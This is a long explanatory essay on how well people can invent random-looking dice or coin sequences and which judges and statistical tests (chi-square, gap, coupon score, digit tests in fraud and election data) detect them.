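In an undergraduate thesis, Thomas (2009) compared people's digits with dice rolls, digits of π and computer-generated numbers. Most people passed a test of whether each digit appeared about equally often, but half of the dice sequences failed it. A fair die would fail only about one time in twenty at the usual standard, so either the dice were uneven or the standard was unusually strict. More of the human sequences failed as the tests became more demanding. The evidence therefore favors Bains and Figurska's group on untrained people, although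 a short list can still pass many tests.

### Methods that need no dice

Some methods avoid the need for haphazard choices. The simplest is to recite π without the digits that a die lacks. Its first 26 digits give twenty rolls:

3 1 4 1 5 2 6 5 3 5 3 2 3 4 6 2 6 4 3 3.

Many observers would recognise this opening. Further along, the forger keeps six digits in ten on average, so needs to remember about 33 digits for every 20 rolls.

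Many people know a poem or a prayer by heart, and a forger can turn one into a sequence of numbers from 1 to 6. The forger numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, divides each number by 6 and writes down the remainder, with 6 in place of 0. One participant in the 2023 experiment on instructions typed a remembered text in Morse code, and the researchers excluded those results.

The letters alone do not imitate a fair die well. The common letters H, N and T all become 2, while only D, J, P and V become 4. In ordinary English, about 23 per cent of the results are 2s and only 7 per cent are 4s. Neighbouring letters also depend on each other, since T often comes before H.

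A better method, usually attributed to the mathematician George Marsaglia, needs only simple arithmetic. Start with a two-digit number from 01 to 58. Multiply its last digit by 6 and add its first digit to get the next number, then repeat. Starting from 23, the next number is 6 × 3 + 2 = 20, followed by 6 × 0 + 2 = 02 and 6 × 2 + 0 = 12. The series continues

23, 20, 02, 12, 13, 19, 55, 35, 33, 21, 08, 48, 52, …

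The last digits are 3 0 2 2 3 9 5 5 3 1 8 8 2, and leaving out 0, 7, 8 and 9 gives the rolls 3 2 2 3 5 5 3 1 2. Each step has the same effect as multiplying the number by 6 and keeping the remainder after division by 59. The series passes through all 58 possible numbers before it repeats, giving each face exactly six times.

The method corrects two of people's worst habits, which are avoiding repeats and favouring certain digits. But the sequence of rolls starts again after 36 digits. Before any digits are left out, a 3 can be followed only by 8, 9, 0, 1, 2 or 3. An observer who suspects the method can also try all 58 starting numbers to see whether one reproduces the list.

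### Following a rule the observer does not know

A person who uses Marsaglia's method chooses only the starting number, and the rule fixes everything else, so the list is at best pseudorandom. The method can produce at most 58 different lists of twenty rolls, compared with 3.7 × 10¹⁵ for a fair die.

Neuringer acknowledged that his students could have passed his tests in a similar way, by following an equation or memorising a long list of random numbers. An observer who knew the equation or the list could then have predicted every press. He preferred the explanation that people have an internal source of variability, and that the students learned through feedback to adjust its output. On that view, even someone who knew everything about a person's history and surroundings could not predict each choice much better than chance. His experiments fit this explanation but cannot establish it, because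 the key presses alone do not show what produced them.

A forger's rule is good enough if the observer doesn't know it and doesn't have time to work it out. But it can only disguise the few choices that went into it. Combining several separate choices can make each digit harder to predict, even for an observer who knows the method.

### Combining weak choices

Suppose a person tries to choose 0 and 1 equally often but chooses 1 with probability 0.6. The *exclusive-or* of two such choices is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If the choices are independent, they differ with probability

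0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

Combining this result with a third choice gives 1 with probability 0.48 × 0.4 + 0.52 × 0.6 = 0.504. The distance from one half has fallen from 0.1 to 0.02 and then to 0.004. Each new choice sometimes reverses the result so far and sometimes leaves it alone, which evens out the two possibilities. With n choices, the probability of a 1 is

½ − ½(−0.2)ⁿ.

For dice, the equivalent is to add two digits and subtract 6 if the total exceeds 6, so 5 + 4 becomes 3 (addition *modulo 6*). If one digit is fair and independent of the other, the result is fair even if the other is heavily biased, because adding the biased digit only reorders six equally likely faces.

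Adding two biased digits also usually gives a fairer result than using either alone. If the forger adds the numbers from two letters in unrelated parts of a text, each face comes up about 16 to 18 per cent of the time, compared with 7 to 23 per cent with a single letter. But someone who chooses only 2, 4 and 6 will never get an odd total, no matter how many choices he adds.

The calculation assumes that the choices are independent, which people's choices are not. Suppose someone invents coin tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, but switches sides 59 per cent of the time. The exclusive-or of two neighbouring tosses is 1 whenever they differ, so combining the tosses turns a balanced series into one that is 59 per cent 1s.

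The same thing happens with invented dice. Suppose someone uses every face equally often but repeats a digit only 8 per cent of the time, as in the mental dice task, and otherwise chooses evenly among the other five. The sum of two neighbouring digits is even when both are odd or both are even. This happens with probability

0.08 + 0.92 × 2/5 = 0.448,

although a fair die would give an even total half the time.

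Writing two separate lists and adding them place by place avoids this problem, but the lists may still be related. Before training, four of Neuringer's seven students differed from the computer on a statistic comparing each trial with the previous one. Schulz and colleagues found that a person's habits carry over from one sequence to another, even a week later. Favouring the same numbers in both lists does little harm if the choices are otherwise independent, as in the first example, where both choices had the same bias. Following the same pattern in both lists can do more harm. If one list runs 1 2 3 4 5 6 and the other 3 4 5 6 1 2, their sum is 4 6 2 4 6 2.

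A forger can reduce the risk by hiding the first list before he writes the second, or by drawing the two lists from unrelated sources. For instance, he might add remembered digits of π to numbers taken from a poem. An observer would have to identify both sources, and the starting place in each, to reproduce the combined list.

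## How well can another person tell an invented sequence from a real one?

An observer who judges a list by eye has to rely on their own idea of what chance looks like. If the forger shares that idea, the list may look random to both of them, even if it is very different from the rolls of a fair die.

### What looks random to a judge

Most experiments on judging randomness use sequences of two symbols. Falk and Konold gave people sets of ten sequences and asked how likely it was that a fair coin had produced each one. The sequences had nearly equal numbers of Xs and Os, but their alternation rates ran from 0.1 to 1. In one experiment, 97 people rated sequences of 21 symbols, and in another, 175 people rated sequences of 41. The table combines these ratings with those of 219 people in Falk's 1975 study, rescaled so that the lowest average is 0 and the highest is 1. The last column shows how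 hard it is to predict each symbol from the one before.

| Alternation rate | Perceived randomness | Unpredictability (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

People rated sequences that alternate 80 per cent of the time as more random than sequences that alternate half the time, as those from a fair coin usually do. In 41 tosses, a fair coin alternates at least 80 per cent of the time only about once in 11,000 attempts.

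A few participants gave every sequence the same rating, reasoning that all sequences of the same length are equally probable. That is true for a fair coin, but a person inventing sequences is more likely to produce some than others.

Falk and Konold propose that people silently try to encode a sequence, for example by describing or memorising it, and call it random when they fail. "Six Xs" is an easy description, while "XO three times" takes more effort to check. Their score based on this idea gives one point for each run of a single symbol and two for each stretch of alternation, using whichever division of the sequence gives the lowest total. XXXOXOXOOO scores 4, with one point for XXX, two for OXOX and one for OOO.

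Falk and Konold measured directly how hard the 21-symbol sequences were to encode by having 80 people memorise them and another 80 copy them in pieces. Both tasks were hardest at alternation rates of 0.6 and 0.7. The average randomness ratings correlated at 0.94 with each measure of difficulty and 0.95 with the simple score, but only 0.63 with unpredictability. These correlations are between averages, which hide large differences between individuals. Falk and Konold concede that their results fit the representativeness heuristic equally well, because sequences that look balanced in every part are also the hardest to encode.

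Zhao, Hahn and Osherson (2014), in *Perception and Identification of Random Events*, found that a pattern can be harder to encode and still look less random. They made 16-by-16 grids of coloured cells, some of them symmetrical about a diagonal. Students were worse at noticing that ten cells had changed colour when the grid was symmetrical, so by this measure the symmetrical grids were harder to encode. Yet other students usually picked the symmetrical grid as the less random of a pair, and all of them mentioned the symmetry as a reason. The encoding account therefore doesn't seem to hold for every kind of pattern, though it may still hold for short strings, since spotting a changed cell is a different task from memorising a whole sequence.

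### When judge and forger share the same mistake

People who invent coin tosses switch between heads and tails about 59% of the time, which is close to the rate that judges find most random. An invented sequence can therefore look more random than a real one. In a 1991 study by Lisanby and Lockhead, which Falk and Konold cite, judges called human-made strings random significantly more often than strings from a random source.

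Researchers can make the same mistake. In 1962 Alberoni showed people a supposedly random sequence of 49 symbols, and all of them agreed that it was random. The sequence alternated 81 per cent of the time. A fair coin would alternate at least that often in about one of every 130,000 sequences of the same length. Falk and Konold suspect that Alberoni made the sequence up.

Software designers sometimes want sequences that look random to people. *Effective Generation of Subjectively Random Binary Sequences* (Sanderson, 2007) describes an algorithm that adds one symbol at a time and keeps the last eight looking disorderly. The resulting sequences contain only very short runs. Sanderson reports that they make up less than 10 per cent of all sequences of 20 or more symbols, so a judge who accepted only these would reject over 90 per cent of the sequences of that length that a fair coin produces.

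None of these experiments used dice, but people who avoid repeating a digit because others seem overdue may well find repetitions suspicious in someone else's list. In that case, they would distrust a typical list of twenty real rolls, which contains about three repetitions, and accept an invented list with one.

### What changes when the judge knows the alternative

Judges can do better if they know how invented sequences differ from real ones. Lopes and Oden (1987), in *Distinguishing Between Random and Nonrandom Events*, asked people whether short strings came from a random process. Half the strings came from the equivalent of a fair coin, and the rest from a source that either repeated or alternated too often. Some judges knew nothing about the biased source, some knew what kind of bias it had, and others were told the right answer after each string.

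Judges took long runs and symmetry as signs of a nonrandom source and frequent alternation as a sign of a random one, so they were worse at detecting the source that alternated too much. Describing the bias to them and giving them feedback both improved their performance. People with statistical training did better, but their answers followed a similar pattern.

Lopes and Oden interpret the results by distinguishing two ways of doing the task. A judge who knows nothing about the other possible source can only ask whether a string looks too odd for a fair coin, while a judge who knows about it can ask which source makes the string more probable. For example, the string HTHHTHTH changes sides at six of its seven opportunities. A fair coin changes sides at least that often in one of every 16 such strings, so this one is not especially odd. But a source that alternates 80 per cent of the time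 is nearly seven times as likely as a fair coin to produce it.

In *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the judges who knew nothing about the bias. Half of the eight-symbol strings they saw were random, but the best-fitting model implied that the judges leaned towards "nonrandom" before they considered the pattern.

### Seeing a difference without knowing which is which

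A judge may see that two sequences come from different sources and still be wrong about which is random. Zhao and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. They showed students a square of 3,600 green and blue dots for a second and a half. One half of the square was random and the other had a fixed alternation rate. Twenty students had to say whether the boundary between the halves was vertical or horizontal, and their instructions never mentioned randomness. Another twenty saw the halves with a gap between them and had to say which was random.

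Students found the boundary between the random and nonrandom halves 87.4 per cent of the time but picked the random half only 75.4 per cent of the time. A computer program that compared alternation rates scored about 97 and 98 per cent on the two tasks, so the second was not intrinsically harder. When the nonrandom half alternated 56 per cent of the time, students found the boundary in 59 per cent of trials but picked the random half in only 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

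The gap was similar when the students watched lines rotate clockwise or anticlockwise in small steps. They could tell which lines moved differently 71.6 per cent of the time but identified the random ones only 57.1 per cent of the time. At an alternation rate of 0.58, they were right in 20 per cent of trials. That is well below half, though the exact figure is uncertain because it comes from only 40 answers.

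Zhao and colleagues conclude that the bias towards alternation lies in people's concept of randomness, since it did not appear when students only had to find the boundary. However, *Detecting deviations from randomness* reports that people distinguished random patterns from overly repetitive ones more easily than from overly alternating ones, even when their instructions didn't mention randomness. Some of the forger's advantage may therefore come from what people can see, as well as from what they believe about randomness.

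The mistaken concept is at least easy to correct. When Zhao and colleagues told students after each of 510 trials whether they had correctly picked the random half, the students' accuracy rose to match that of students who looked for the boundary. Feedback did not improve accuracy on the boundary task. The students who improved may have learned what randomness looks like, or only how to recognise the nonrandom half and choose the other one. An observer needs only the second skill to catch forgers, but acquiring it requires seeing examples of forged sequences.

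### A contest between forgers and judges

In December 2020 Eric Neyman ran a contest on LessWrong, a discussion website. He published the results in *Pseudorandomness contest*, under the name UnexpectedValues. Each of 62 people had ten minutes to write a string of 150 0s and 1s, using only their own minds and anything they had memorised. Neyman mixed their strings with 62 that a computer had generated at random. Judges then gave the probability that each of the 124 strings was real, meaning computer-generated.

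Neyman received 27 sets of answers, 26 from individuals and one from a team of two. The rules in *pseudorandomness contest round 2* let judges write computer programs and read about ways of detecting fakes, but not use anyone else's code to detect them. Neyman estimates that the average judge spent a few hours on the task and that some spent more than ten.

The forgers' most common mistake was to make too few long runs. Ten of the 62 invented strings had no run of five or more identical digits, compared with only 0.5 per cent of random strings of that length.

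One of the ten forgers used a method that was unlikely to produce long runs. He or she compared successive letters, writing 0 if a letter came later in the alphabet than the one before and 1 if it came earlier. Four 0s in a row require five letters in alphabetical order. The fifth is likely to be near the end of the alphabet, so the next letter will probably come earlier in the alphabet and break the run.

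If the letters are all different and in random order, six successive letters are in alphabetical order once in 720 times, whereas a fair coin gives five 0s in a row once in 32. The method also alternates too often. The digit changes whenever the middle letter of three successive letters is the earliest or latest of them in the alphabet, which happens in four of their six possible orders. The expected alternation rate is therefore about two-thirds, within the range that Falk and Konold's participants found most random. The string might have satisfied a casual reader, but anyone who counted the runs would have been suspicious.

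Other methods had different faults. One forger assigned each letter of the alphabet to one of the two digits and got only 57 1s. A fair coin gives a count that uneven, in either direction, about 0.3 per cent of the time. Two strings contained long stretches of π with each digit recorded only as odd or even. Ben Edelman, who came second among the judges, looked for π and found them, but the winning team did not. Birthdays are a much better source, but the forger who used them ran out and switched to song lyrics.

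### How often the forgers succeeded

Neyman scored each forger by the average probability that judges gave to the forger's string being real. He gave more weight to judges with higher scores and ignored those who scored below zero. The invented strings averaged 39.4 per cent, with a median of 45.7. They fell into two clusters, one that the judges recognised fairly easily as fake and one that largely fooled them.

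Jenny Kaufmann's string scored highest, at 69.4 per cent, and the next two got 68.8 and 68.6. The better judges typically gave a real string about 60 to 65 per cent, so the best forgeries looked slightly more real than most of the computer's strings.

Even so, the judges as a group did well. They considered only five of the 62 real strings more likely fake than real, compared with a majority of the invented ones. The weighting overstates their accuracy a little, because it gave more weight to judges who had done well on these same strings, but Neyman thinks the effect is small.

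The judges had good reason not to give a typical real string much more than a 65 per cent chance of being real. An invented string may have a glaring fault, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a string is real, because a good forgery lacks one too. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 24 of the 124 strings as invented and can't tell the rest apart. Of the remaining 100 strings, 62 are real, so the judge should give each a 62 per cent chance.

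### Why most judges did worse than someone who knew nothing

If a judge gave probability p that a string was real, the score for that string was

1 − 4(1 − p)² if it was real, and 1 − 4p² if it was invented.

Judges scored 0 for answering 50 per cent, whether the sequence was real or invented. If they answered with complete certainty, they gained 1 point for being right and lost 3 for being wrong. Under this rule, judges can expect the most points by stating the probability they believe.

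Of the 27 entries, 14 had a negative total and would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. The average was −5.5, the median was −1.4, and the winning team scored 28.5 out of a possible 124. Scores were this low even though everyone could get a free point, because one invented string contained a 9 and Neyman had told everyone to give it 0 per cent.

Most of the low scorers could probably tell real strings from fake ones to some extent, but they were far too sure of themselves. Suppose a judge is right about 70 per cent of the strings, which almost nobody managed, and claims 90 per cent confidence every time. Each correct answer earns 0.96 and each wrong one loses 2.24, so the average is

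0.7 × 0.96 − 0.3 × 2.24 = 0.

This judge would expect a total of about 79 points and get nothing.

The same calculation gives the score that each real judge should have expected from their stated probabilities, and all 27 entries scored lower. Everyone whose expected score was above 50 finished below zero, while all but one of those with lower expected scores finished above zero. Neyman also calculated how far each judge should have moved every answer towards 50 per cent. The average was 47 per cent of the way, which would turn an answer of 90 per cent into about 71 per cent. The figure was only 7 per cent for Edelman and 82 per cent for the most overconfident judge.

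Some of the overconfidence came from bad luck. Two of the real strings had far fewer 0s than 1s, and judges lost points by reasonably dismissing them as fakes. Without those two strings, the three best-calibrated entries would have been about right, but the others would still have been overconfident. Some judges also exaggerated their confidence on purpose, hoping a few lucky guesses would win a prize. That was probably a poor strategy with 124 strings, and the top three entries were all among the four best calibrated.

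Another cause was that judges didn't know how much weight to give a suspicious feature. Like Lopes and Oden's uninformed judges, one said afterwards that he could calculate how often a feature would appear in random strings but had no idea how often it would appear in invented ones.

### How the best judges did it

The winning team, Scy Yoon and William Ehlhardt, plotted each string by the average length of its runs and the standard deviation of those lengths, which measures how much they vary. They also plotted many computer-generated strings, which formed a fairly narrow cloud. Any of the 124 strings far outside the cloud was probably fake.

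Many judges checked the average run length, but few checked the spread. A fair coin's runs average 2 in length, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A forger who cycles through runs of one, two and three digits also averages 2, but with a standard deviation of only 0.8. In the plot, the run lengths of at least two invented strings clearly varied too little, and those of two others varied too much. Most judges had missed these strings.

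Yoon and Ehlhardt were confident that 13 strings were fakes when Edelman was not, and they were right about 11 of them. They also lost nine points because they were completely certain that three real strings were fakes. Edelman was worse at spotting fakes but better at judging how sure to be, and he finished with 25.8. He would have narrowly won under a scoring rule with a larger penalty for confident mistakes.

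The third-place judge, who scored 21.0, later calculated that he would have scored 18.4 by using only the number of runs, still enough for the top five. Counting only the 1s would have given him −1.8. The number of runs is another measure of the alternation rate, so the best single clue was the one that untrained judges misread.

The average of all the judges' answers for each string would have scored 19.5, level with fourth place, even though the typical judge scored below zero. The judges made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out, and averaging also pulled extreme answers towards 50 per cent.

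Among people who took part in both halves of the contest, scores as a forger and as a judge were not correlated. A good judge can take hours to count runs and compare the strings with computer-generated ones, but a forger has only ten minutes and no aids, and must avoid the faults a judge looks for while writing.

### How far the contest carries over to a list of die rolls

The contestants were volunteers with an interest in the problem, so they were probably better than most people at both forging and judging. Many of the judges used computers, so their results are weak evidence of how well someone can judge a list by eye. The judges also had 150 digits per string to examine. Twenty die rolls have only about as many possible outcomes as 52 coin tosses, so they give a judge much less evidence of a forger's habits.

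The judges also knew that exactly half of the strings were real, so they could start by giving each string a 50 per cent chance of being real and raise their estimates for the others whenever they ruled one out. Someone who receives a single list of supposed die rolls has no other lists to compare it with and doesn't know how common forgery is.

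## Which statistical tests catch invented digits, and how many digits do they need?

An observer with only one list can still compare it with what a fair die usually produces. A *significance test* does this for one feature at a time, such as the number of repetitions. The observer measures the feature and calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability that a fair die would give a result at least as unusual as the one in the list. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, usually 5 or 1 per cent, the observer rejects the claim that the digits came from a fair die.

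With a limit of 5 per cent, the observer wrongly rejects up to one genuine list in twenty. The test's *power*, the share of invented lists it catches, depends on the forger's habits and the length of the list.

Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, warn against reading the p-value as the probability that the hypothesis is true. A p-value of 2 per cent means that a fair die would produce a result this unusual in one list out of fifty. The chance that the list is genuine can differ from 2 per cent, because it also depends on how likely forgery was in the first place.

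### Sixty claimed rolls

Suppose someone claims to have rolled a die 60 times. Their list contains nine 1s, eleven 2s, ten 3s, ten 4s, nine 5s and eleven 6s. In four of the 59 pairs of consecutive rolls, both numbers are the same.

The usual check on the face counts is the *chi-square test*. For each face, the observer squares the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, divides by E, and adds up the six results:

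χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.4.

Because the six counts must add up to 60, only five of them can vary freely, so statisticians compare the total with a chi-square distribution with five *degrees of freedom*. A fair die gives a total of 5 on average and more than 11.07 in about 5 per cent of lists. A total of 0.4 is therefore no evidence of a loaded die.

An observer who fears a forgery should find a total this low suspicious, because its probability under the chi-square distribution is only about 0.5 per cent. That distribution is an approximation. The exact probabilities of all 121 sets of counts at least this even add up to 0.8 per cent.

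People tend to balance their digits too evenly. *Indicators of the human origin of numbers* (Grigoriev, 2024) describes an experiment by Boland and Hutchinson in which students each wrote 25 random digits. For 49 per cent of the students, 12 or 13 of the digits came from the lower half of the range, which is as even a split as 25 digits allow. Chance would produce such a split 31 per cent of the time.

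The number of repetitions is also unusual. A fair die repeats with probability 1/6 at each of the 59 places, so it gives 9.8 repetitions on average. The probability of exactly r repetitions is

C(59, r) × (1/6)ʳ × (5/6)⁵⁹⁻ʳ,

where C(59, r) is the number of ways to choose r places out of 59. Adding the probabilities for 0 to 4 repetitions gives 2.3 per cent.

The same formula gives the number of rolls the repetition count needs. The table assumes a forger who repeats at 8 per cent of places, the average in the mental dice task. For each length, it uses the highest cut-off that rejects no more than 5 per cent of genuine lists.

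| Rolls | Repetitions at or below which the observer rejects | Share of genuine lists rejected | Share of invented lists rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 3.1% | 21% |
| 60 | 4 | 2.3% | 49% |
| 100 | 10 | 4.7% | 83% |
| 200 | 24 | 4.6% | 98% |

Real forgers vary more than this. No number of rolls would expose one who repeats as often as a die does, but others are much easier to catch. In Boland and Hutchinson's experiment, 70 per cent of students wrote 25 digits without using the same digit twice in a row. With ten possible digits, a random sequence of that length would do so about 8 per cent of the time.

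### Gaps, complete sets and compression

Counting repetitions uses only neighbouring digits, but a person who avoids 4 4 may also avoid 4 1 4 and 4 1 6 4. An observer can measure this with the *gap* between a digit and its next appearance, which is 1 for an immediate repetition. For a fair die, the probability of a gap of s is

(5/6)ˢ⁻¹ × 1/6.

For a fair die, the mean gap is 6 but the median is only 4, because short gaps are the most common. Someone who keeps choosing overdue faces writes many gaps of 5, 6 or 7 and few of 1 or 2. This raises the median, but the mean stays near 6 because the gaps for each face add up to almost the length of the list, whatever order the digits are in.

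The *coupon score* measures how quickly a person cycles through the faces. The observer counts the digits until all six faces have appeared, starts again from the next digit, and averages the results. When k faces are still missing, a fair die takes 6/k rolls on average to produce one of them, so a complete set takes

6/6 + 6/5 + 6/4 + 6/3 + 6/2 + 6/1 = 14.7 rolls.

These measures can lead to different verdicts on the same list. The mixed list of twenty digits from the first section has four repetitions, slightly more than average for a die. But if we mark the end of each complete set, it reads

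4 1 1 6 3 5 2 | 2 6 4 1 3 3 3 5 | 6 2 4 1 5.

The first set takes seven digits and the second takes eight. A fair die completes two sets within 15 rolls only about 1.2 per cent of the time. The median gap of 7 is also high. An observer would have reason to doubt this list from its coupon score, but not from a count of repetitions alone.

A *compression test* can detect patterns the observer didn't anticipate. A compression program replaces repeated stretches of digits with short references to the earlier copy. Rolls of a fair die need about 2.58 bits each on average (log₂ 6), so a long list that shrinks well below that probably has some structure. But twenty rolls contain few repeated stretches. The test is also poorly suited to short invented lists because their digits usually recur too little rather than too much.

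### Comparing the measures on 830 people

Angelike and Musch compared dozens of measures in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*. They used the 830 sequences of 200 digits from 1 to 9 that people had clicked on a grid, and 830 sequences of the same length that RANDOM.ORG had generated from atmospheric noise. The participants had some incentive to try, because the 30 most random sequences earned a €5 bonus. The researchers excluded one person who admitted to using a ten-sided die.

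RANDOM.ORG's page on its tests, *Statistical Analysis*, calls the question of whether its numbers are really random "surprisingly hard to answer". But the choice of source made little difference here, as Angelike and Musch got almost the same results with a second batch of noise and with a computer's pseudorandom digits.

For each measure, the researchers fitted a formula that turned a sequence's score into the probability that a person had produced it. They fitted it to a random sample of the sequences, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Half of the sequences came from people, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

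| Measure | Correct with 200 digits | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Phi index, blocks of four | 96% | Improves steadily with length |
| Median gap | 94% | Already close to 90% with 20 digits |
| Algorithmic complexity, blocks of ten | 94% | Already close to 90% with 20 digits |
| Coupon score | 92% | Changes little |
| Block entropy, blocks of three | 89% | Near guessing with 20 digits |
| Compression (Lempel–Ziv) | 73% | Weak even with all 200 digits |
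| Evenness of digit counts | 44% | 78% with 20 digits |

The *phi index* compares how often a digit repeats at a certain distance with how often it should, given the repeats at shorter distances. For blocks of four, that distance is three places. The best single clue in 200 digits was therefore that people too rarely repeated the digit they had used three places earlier.

Evenness is the only measure in the table that became less useful as the list grew. People used the nine digits too equally in their first 20 choices, but across 200 choices their counts were about as uneven as the counts in the noise. The formula was then fitted only to accidental differences, which explains how it could do slightly worse than guessing on new sequences.

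*Block entropy* measures how evenly a sequence uses the possible blocks of a given length, so it can reveal favourite patterns such as 7 4 1. It needs a long sequence, because there are 729 possible blocks of three digits and a person takes time to repeat a favourite. Even with 100 digits, block entropy did worse than algorithmic complexity did with 20.

Algorithmic complexity distinguished the human sequences from the noise well, but the human sequences scored as *more* complex. With nine digits to choose from, the most complex block of ten uses nearly all of them once, and people who cycle through the digits write blocks like this. An observer who took the most complex lists to be the most random would therefore tend to choose the invented ones.

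Combining clues can make a test less accurate. The *block decomposition method* adds up the complexity of the blocks in a sequence but adds little for repeated blocks. Cycling raises a person's score, and favourite patterns lower it. With blocks of five or six digits, these effects increasingly cancelled out as the sequences grew longer, and accuracy fell.

Measures of counting up and down did little better than guessing at any sequence length, even though counting is a well-established habit. The grid may partly explain this, since 3 and 4 are far apart on it. However, Angelike and Musch cite an earlier study in which people produced similar results whether they clicked on the grid or spoke.

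With 20 digits, the median gap classifies nearly 90 per cent of lists correctly, while the repetition count catches only 21 per cent of invented ones. This is partly because the median gap uses more of the list than a comparison of neighbouring digits does. The two figures also measure different things, since a classifier that is right 90 per cent of the time may wrongly reject one genuine list in ten, while the repetition count rejects about one in thirty.

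The results may not carry over exactly to dice, which have six possible outcomes instead of nine. The participants also worked at a fixed pace and couldn't revise their answers, whereas a forger can.

### Guessing the next digit

Nobody can predict a fair die, so an observer can also test a list by guessing each digit from the ones before it. If the digits came from a fair die, an average of n/6 out of n guesses would be correct, with a standard deviation of √(5n)/6. A much higher score suggests that the digits follow a pattern.

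In the 1950s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a machine that played matching pennies against people in this way. It recorded whether the player won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they changed their choice in between, which gives eight possible situations. If the player had responded the same way the last two times a situation came up, the machine bet that they would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random.

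The computer scientist Scott Aaronson later wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right about 70 per cent of the time.

Hackaday, a website about electronics and programming projects, describes a similar script that tallies every combination of five key presses. The script takes $1 from the player for each correct guess and pays $1.05 for each wrong one, so it makes money if more than 51.2 per cent of its guesses are right. In 100,000 simulated series of 200 pseudorandom presses, its accuracy averaged 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Hackaday presents 57 per cent as the script's success rate against people, but that figure is only the simulated average plus two standard deviations, a score the script would rarely exceed against random presses.

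Someone as predictable as Aaronson's typical player would soon be easy to detect. If the presses are random, a program guesses at least 20 out of 30 correctly about 5 per cent of the time. If it can predict 70 per cent of a person's presses, it reaches that score 73 per cent of the time, though it first needs some earlier presses to learn from.

Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) found that the same approach works with digits. In their paper, *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*, 20 students each produced two series of 300 digits from 1 to 9. The researchers scored the patterns in one series, again counting near misses. To predict a digit in the other series, they tried all nine digits after the preceding ones and chose the one that completed the highest-scoring pattern.

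Guessing the next digit at random would be right 11 per cent of the time. Always choosing the person's favourite digit was right 14 per cent of the time, and using the previous seven digits raised this to 27 per cent. Results for individual students ranged from 14 to 46 per cent. Patterns from another person's series also helped, probably because people share habits such as avoiding repetition, but they helped less.

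At 27 per cent accuracy, an observer would again need about 30 guesses. Chance alone would produce at least seven correct guesses out of 30 about 4 per cent of the time, while an observer guessing the digits of a person of average predictability would get that many about 74 per cent of the time. But this assumes the observer already has 300 digits by the same person, which few people who receive a list of die rolls would have.

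An observer who knows only that forgers avoid repetition can try to predict each roll by guessing any face except the previous one. If a forger repeats 8 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses evenly, these guesses are right 18.4 per cent of the time, compared with 16.7 per cent for a fair die. Catching four out of five such forgers this way would take about 2,900 rolls. Counting repetitions catches slightly more of them with only 100 rolls, because it measures the habit directly and the observer doesn't have to guess which of the other five faces comes next.

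### Suspect data in laboratories and elections

Fraud investigators use similar tests on numbers that people claim to have measured or counted, usually concentrating on the last digits. If a machine counts radioactive decays and gives 5,179, a second count of the same sample might give 5,118 or 5,134. The last digit is effectively random, so in a large set of genuine counts, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about a tenth of the time.

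The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) investigates misconduct in health research. ORI's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution* describes a notebook that contained both genuine and fabricated counts. The researcher could not have measured the fabricated counts, because the radioactive spots that should have gone into the counter were still on the experimental sheets. The last digits of the fabricated counts differed significantly from an even distribution, while those of the genuine counts did not. ORI found the same contrast in a published table, between the one column that notebooks did not support and the other columns.

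These cases are persuasive because the suspect last digits can be compared with those from the same laboratory's genuine measurements. ORI also used digit tests in its case against the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, who was cleared on appeal.

Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995), in *Data fabrication*, tested whether people can fake such digits on purpose. They asked volunteers to imagine running a state lottery and having to replace missing three-digit results with random ones. Many could not produce an even distribution of digits. Across 8,280 digits, the most common was 1, followed by 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8 and 5. People did best with the first digit of each number, but doing well in one position did not predict doing well in another.

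Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, applied the idea to election returns. They proved that, under weak assumptions, the last digits of vote counts should be evenly distributed. In practice, this mainly requires that the counts are not bunched within a narrow range and that few are very small.

In Sweden's 2002 election, which nobody suspected of fraud, each last digit appeared about equally often. In the 2003 presidential election in Plateau state, Nigeria, far too many last digits were zeros. The chi-square test gave a p-value of about 1 per cent for the ruling party's votes and less than 0.01 per cent for the main opposition party's votes, the totals and the numbers of registered voters.

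Beber and Scacco argue that the extra zeros did not come from honest officials rounding their totals. Rounding would often make a total differ from the sum of the party votes, but wards with suspicious digits had no more addition errors than the others. They also found too many zeros in Senegal's disputed 2007 election but not in its 2000 election, which observers considered clean.

These replies make innocent rounding less likely, but the digits do not look much like failed attempts at randomness either. Without the zeros, the Nigerian digits were not significantly uneven (p = 11 per cent). Beber and Scacco had also expected too few pairs of equal final digits, as in 233, but these were if anything too common. They point out that the test for repetition has little power in small wards. That can explain a missed shortage, but not an apparent excess. They attribute the zeros to officials choosing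 round totals and then working backwards to party votes that added up.

In *Detecting election fraud*, Mack and Stoetzer paid 104 people to inconspicuously alter the results from 90 Canadian polling stations in favour of one party. The last-digit test caught only 21 per cent of the forgeries, and only one of the 26 in which the party needed just a narrow win. Many people changed the results of only a few stations, altered only the first digits, or swapped two parties' votes, which keeps the same digits.

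Digit tests also did no better than chance in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, which compared methods on 21 genuine and 28 fabricated data sets from a standard psychology experiment. Tests based on the variability of the data, the relationships between measurements and the size of the effects did much better.

Both results are discouraging for investigators, but they apply less to die rolls. Someone who alters election results can leave most of the genuine digits unchanged, while a person who invents sixty rolls has to make up every one. But an observer of die rolls can check only the digits and their order, because there are no relationships between measurements for the forger to get wrong.

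### What it takes to pass

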